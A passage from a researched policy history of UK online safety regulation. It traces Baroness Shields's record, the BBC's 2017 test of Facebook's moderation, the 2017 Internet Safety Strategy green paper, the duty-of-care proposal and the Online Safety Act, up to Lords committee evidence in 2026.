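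Ofcom had by then opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 per cent of the services had introduced checks or blocked UK users. It had fined seven providers, the largest penalty being £1.35 million. Howse (2026), in *Porn sites get UK age-check compliance warning as watchdog details recent fine*, reported that Ofcom could not identify one of those providers, whose site it had fined £630,000. Shields's scheme would have met the same difficulty. The last step in the 2017 process was stronger in this respect, because an order to internet providers to block a site does not depend on finding its owner.

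Greenberg reported that Pornhub stopped accepting new UK users in February 2026 and called the British rules a "failed system". The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it was right that competitors without checks had gained an advantage.

### The BBC test and guidance for social media

On 15 March 2017 the Labour peer Baroness Nye asked whether the government would create statutory guidance to make social media sites deal with online abuse. She said that in a BBC test the week before, Facebook had removed only 18 of "over 100" images of children that the BBC had questioned.

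Her figures were almost exactly right. The BBC's *Is Facebook failing to remove obscene content from its pages* gives the total as 100 images, which reporters flagged through Facebook's system because they appeared to break its rules on nudity and obscenity. Facebook left 82 up. Fortune (2017) reported that some showed girls who looked under 16 in sexualised poses, and that at least one appeared to come from a video of child abuse. The BBC also flagged the profiles of five convicted sex offenders, whom Facebook's rules barred from having accounts, but Facebook removed none of the profiles.

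When the BBC sent Facebook examples at the company's request, Facebook reported the journalists to the police. It called this standard practice for images of child exploitation, and said it had since removed everything that was illegal or against its rules. The figure of 18 therefore reflects Facebook's response to ordinary user reports, before it knew that a broadcaster was asking. Because reporters chose the images, the test does not measure how often Facebook's moderators were wrong overall, but it was strong evidence that reports about serious material could fail.

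Shields told Nye that the government should keep its position under review but that a full response needed "more than just legislation". She said most platforms were based overseas and technology changed too fast for legal duties to keep up. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, then asked when the government would make its existing guide for social media companies binding, arguing that the BBC case showed they were not following it. Shields answered that statutory guidance was "one of a range of options" (Parallel Parliament, 2017). She later said that companies complied with the existing guidance.

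She offered no evidence for that claim, and the BBC test counted against it. Facebook could say it had a reporting system, as the guide advised, but users needed that system to produce the right decision. But Shields did not rule out legislation, and told peers that a green paper on internet safety was due before the summer.

### Where she drew the line

The reasons Shields gave against regulating social media do not explain why she accepted a law on pornography, because pornography sites were also mostly overseas and their technology also changed. For those sites, she was willing to deal with both problems by giving a regulator power over payments and access in the UK.

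The content was a more important difference. A site either checks that its users are adults or does not, and the law already restricted the sale of explicit DVDs to licensed shops. Shields told peers in March 2017 that online abuse was always harmful but "not always illegal", so a regulator might have to rule on lawful speech. This is a good argument for caution about which posts a company must remove, but a weaker one against binding rules on how quickly and carefully it handles reports. Some of the images in the BBC test were illegal in any case.

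Pornography sites also had more to lose by co-operating than internet providers did. A provider could offer filters without losing customers, but a site that introduced age checks when its competitors did not would lose visitors to them, as many sites found in 2025. Voluntary action was therefore unlikely to work for pornography sites, and legislating for them was consistent with Shields's view that regulation should be a last resort. By the same test, though, she had grounds to legislate for small internet providers, most of which had not matched the large companies' filters after two years.

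Her record matches the government's commitments more closely. The manifesto promised a law on age verification, Cameron promised one to protect the filters, and she supported both. The government had made no such promise about small providers or social media, and as a junior minister she could not have made one alone.

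## What did the 2017 green paper propose, and how did it lead to the Online Safety Act?

The green paper of October 2017 largely kept to the voluntary approach of Shields's years in office. Seven months later the government promised to legislate. Its plans then changed from a non-binding code to a legal duty enforced by a regulator.

### The proposals

The UK government's *Internet Safety Strategy* (2017) rested on three principles: behaviour that is unacceptable offline should be unacceptable online, all users should be able to manage risks and stay safe, and technology companies have a responsibility to their users. Ministers had announced the strategy that February as a plan for children and young people, but by October it covered adults too. Bradley (2017) told Parliament that the consultation would close on 7 December.

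The most developed proposal was a code of practice for social media. The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the government to issue one but did not require companies to follow it. A month before the Act passed, Shields had told peers that statutory guidance was only one option. The code would cover bullying, insults and intimidation, but not illegal content. It would explain how companies should take and handle reports from users, and how they should describe their rules. The government also asked about a "comply or explain" system, in which a company would either remove what a user had reported or explain why it would stay up.

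The green paper proposed a levy on social media and communications companies to pay for public awareness and prevention of online harms. The government compared it with the arrangement for gambling, where ministers had the power to impose a levy but companies contributed voluntarily. Most of that money went to the charity GambleAware, which distributed £8.1 million in 2015/16. Ministers planned to ask internet companies for voluntary contributions first and perhaps legislate later.

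An annual transparency report might show how much content users had reported, what share the companies had removed and how each site moderated posts. The proposal addressed a weakness of the voluntary approach, since outsiders had few ways to check whether companies kept their promises.

The government offered start-ups advice on building in safety from the beginning, under the slogan "think safety first". It would work with industry bodies such as Tech City UK, which Shields had once run. The plan to extend UKCCIS to adults also came from the green paper, which proposed a smaller, higher-profile board for the council.

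The government was reviewing the existing rules and would consider, "if necessary", penalties for companies that did not comply.

### Shields's connection with it

The green paper left child sexual exploitation, terrorist use of the internet and extremism to the Home Office. Shields had worked mainly on these subjects since she gave up her domestic brief in December 2016, so the green paper covered little of her work at the time.

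The green paper continued some work from Shields's time at DCMS. Safety by design is the clearest case, because the department planned to adapt the UKCCIS guide for app stores. Three of the topics the government suggested adding to the code (abuse and misuse, illegal content and contact, and privacy) closely match headings in that guide. A UKCCIS technical group, which first met in October 2016 when Shields was still a co-chair, was to grow into a network of engineers. The levy and the "comply or explain" system came from the Conservative manifesto of May 2017, published after she had left the department.

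No evidence has come to light that Shields helped write the green paper. Her duties as Special Representative included supporting the Culture Secretary within the UK, so she may have given advice. But Bradley signed the foreword, which does not mention Shields, and Shields did not claim any part in the paper when she spoke about the strategy in the Lords on 7 November 2017.

In that speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she was much more critical of the companies than before. She endorsed a Lords committee's finding that "self-regulation by industry is failing" and said the time for treating safety by design as a philosophy had passed. Apart from YouTube Kids, she said, none of the major services was suitable for children. Many serious breaches persisted two years after the UKCCIS guide, although in March she had told peers that companies complied with the existing guidance. She wanted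 stronger data protection rights for children in law, but on safety more generally she called for "a coalition of the willing" and did not ask for a regulator. This remedy was much the same as the green paper's, although her criticism was sharper.

### The response of May 2018

Matt Hancock had replaced Bradley as Culture Secretary by the time the government replied to the consultation. The *Government response to the Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper* (2018) drew on survey answers from 528 individuals and 62 organisations. It restated the third principle, that companies had a responsibility to their users, and added the words "and for the content they host". The response attributed this wording to the green paper, which had not contained it.

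Of the individuals who answered each question, 60 per cent had seen inappropriate or harmful content and 41 per cent had experienced online abuse. Only 41 per cent, or 66 people, thought that companies had taken their reports seriously, which means that only about 160 people answered that question. Participation was also voluntary, and people with bad experiences had more reason to take part. The survey is good evidence of what went wrong for some users, but not of how common these problems were.

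The government also misreported one result. Its press release, *New laws to make social media safer*, stated that four in ten people said companies had not taken their concerns seriously, but in the full response, four in ten said companies had taken them seriously.

Charities and companies disagreed about regulation. The NSPCC, a children's charity, said that earlier voluntary codes had made no significant, lasting difference, and a coalition of children's charities wanted a regulator that could impose large fines. The technology companies defended self-regulation, as did the IWF, which could point to its record on abuse images. Sky supported transparency reports but thought they would work only if someone had the power to demand information and penalise refusal.

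Only five companies, which ran 12 of the 39 platforms that the NSPCC had identified as most used by children, answered the consultation. This was the strongest evidence for legislation, because a voluntary code could improve the services of companies that were already co-operating but could not compel the rest to act.

The response included a draft of the code. Under the draft, when a user reported a humiliating post, the platform would acknowledge the report within 24 hours and say when to expect a decision. It would then either remove the post or explain why it had not. The user could block the person responsible, and the platform would direct the user to outside help if needed. The government expected the code to be most relevant to commercial platforms with more than 250,000 UK users. It also published a template for transparency reports and asked for the first figures, covering July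 to September 2018, by the end of that September.

The levy had less support, and only 15 per cent of individuals thought a central levy would be an effective way for companies to contribute. Facebook, Google, Twitter and some charities feared it would disrupt existing funding, and the NSPCC warned companies might simply relabel programmes they already paid for. The government put off a decision until it had more evidence.

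It also promised a white paper by the end of 2018, with plans for laws on both legal and illegal harms. DCMS and the Home Office would write it together, which reunited the two halves of Shields's old brief.

### The companies that stayed away

Hancock gave a further reason for legislating in an interview on the BBC's Andrew Marr Show on 20 May 2018, the day the response came out. He said four of the 14 companies he had invited to talks had come, according to the BBC's *New internet laws pledged as social media firms snub talks*. He said this had given him "a big impetus" to legislate.

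Hancock did make the remark, but the figure of four rests on his account. The BBC's *Tech giants ignored government invitation* noted that he did not say which four had attended. When an MP asked for the names, James (2018), in *Internet*, replied only that the government published details of ministerial meetings every quarter. Seven large companies had joined a government working group on children's mental health, so the industry had not refused all contact.

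The low turnout does not fully explain the change of policy either, because the manifesto had raised the possibility of legislation a year earlier. But Hancock's comments show that the old case for voluntary action had lost its force, since it depended on companies turning up. City A.M.'s *Social media giants snub talks as culture secretary unveils new laws* quotes him describing the argument that companies would do more "because the lawyers won't be involved". Shields had argued much the same at the London summit in 2014.

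### The duty of care

The government had decided to legislate before it had settled on a method. The idea it adopted came from Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped create Ofcom. They developed it in 2018 for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. British employers have one towards their staff, and building owners have one towards visitors. In *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, Perrin and Woods (2018) compared a social network to an office, bar or theme park. They argued that the company running a network should make it reasonably safe, because the company decides how the network works. If someone comes to harm, the company has breached the duty only if it did not take enough care.

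Under existing European rules, a platform was not liable for a user's illegal post unless it knew about the post and failed to remove it promptly. Companies therefore had little legal reason to ask why their services attracted such posts. Woods and Perrin instead wanted to regulate the design of the service, including the software, the rules and the money spent on enforcing them.

They modelled enforcement on pollution control. If a network made it easy, for example, for hundreds of strangers to join in abusing one person, the regulator would first agree with the company and others on how to measure the problem. The company would then pay for changes, perhaps to its messaging or reporting tools, and measure again. If the harm did not fall, or the company refused to co-operate, the regulator could impose penalties.

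In May 2018, Woods and Perrin wanted users to be able to sue over systemic failures. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) dropped that right and proposed instead that designated organisations could complain to the regulator. They recommended Ofcom as the regulator because a new body would take time to set up. They also recommended fines in proportion to a company's turnover.

The green paper had helped them list the harms the duty should cover, although they noted that it described harms more than it proposed definite policies. By March 2019, supporters of their proposal included two parliamentary committees, the NSPCC, the Children's Commissioner and the Labour Party.

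### The white paper

The UK government published its *Online Harms White Paper* in April 2019, several months late. Jeremy Wright, who had succeeded Hancock, and the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, signed it jointly. It described the green paper's approach as voluntary and concluded that existing efforts had "not gone far or fast enough".

It proposed one duty of care, one independent regulator and a single list of harms in three groups:

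| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harms with a clear definition | Child sexual exploitation, terrorist content, hate crime |
| Harms with a less clear definition | Cyberbullying and trolling, disinformation, advocacy of self-harm |
| Legal content unsuitable for children | Under-13s using social media, under-18s using dating apps |

The green paper had dealt mainly with the second and third groups. The white paper brought all three under the same duty. Companies would have to go much further against terrorism and child sexual exploitation than against other harms, and the Home Secretary would have to approve the codes on those two subjects. Any requirement to scan for illegal content would not apply to private channels.

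The regulator would write codes of practice, but a company could use another method if it could show that the method worked at least as well. Companies that broke the duty would face large fines, and the government consulted on making senior managers personally liable and on blocking services that refused to comply.

### Free expression and the 2023 Act

The second group of harms caused the most difficulty, because much of that content was lawful. Open Rights Group's *DCMS publishes White Paper on Internet Safety and Online Harm* called internet regulation a "blunt tool" for complex social problems. The organisation pointed out that ministers had refused to create a state regulator for the press for fear of seeming to control free expression. It also complained that the white paper did not assess the risk to free speech or explain how to protect it.

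The government answered that the regulator would have a legal duty to protect users' rights and would not police truth and accuracy. Woods and Perrin made the better argument that a regulator examining a company's systems need not rule on individual posts, and can check, for example, whether reports reach a moderator quickly. This approach works well for reporting tools and privacy settings but less well for disinformation, because a regulator cannot judge whether a system reduces a harm without some view of which lawful posts are harmful. Even supporters of the duty had doubts about the government's version. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, Carnegie UK Trust welcomed the plans as a significant step, but its main concern was what ministers meant by the duty of care.

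The critics won much of this argument. In November 2022, ministers removed the Online Safety Bill's duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. The Act, which became law in October 2023, requires services to act against illegal content and to protect children from some lawful material, such as posts that promote suicide or self-harm. For adults, the largest services must enforce their own rules consistently and offer tools to filter certain content.

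The Online Safety Act strengthened several proposals from the 2017 green paper. It made transparency reports compulsory for the largest services and systems for users to report content a legal requirement. Codes from Ofcom replaced the voluntary code, and companies must either follow them or match them by other means. The Act's stated aims include making services "safe by design", the phrase that Shields and UKCCIS had promoted. The proposed social media levy was meant to fund education and prevention, but under the Act large companies instead pay fees that cover Ofcom's costs.

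### The Act in 2026

Early evidence of the Act's effect on children is disappointing. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee reviewing the Act, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect. She asked four people who had shaped the law whether it needed fundamental reform (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

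Wright thought not, saying that a list of dos and don'ts would have gone out of date almost as soon as ministers finished it, and that Woods and Perrin had persuaded him to choose a broader duty. New harms were multiplying, so a lack of change might mean the Act was holding them back. The Ofcom finding cannot confirm this, because nobody knows what children would have seen without the Act. Wright also admitted to "a sense of parental responsibility" for the law. He mainly criticised Ofcom, which he thought could use its powers more fully.

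Woods had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions, but she observed that its codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing content and checking ages. This is awkward for a law built on a general duty, which was meant to make companies examine the risks in their own designs. She still opposed starting again, because a new system would take years and give companies a reason to stop complying with the present one, and enforcement had only just begun.

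Damian Collins, who had chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, identified a more basic dispute over whether the Act obliges platforms to look for illegal content proactively. He said Ofcom had told the Lords committee that it does not. Collins disagreed, because the Act requires platforms to prevent users from encountering such content. If Ofcom is right, a company can meet much of its duty by waiting for complaints, which is how Facebook handled the images in the BBC's 2017 test.
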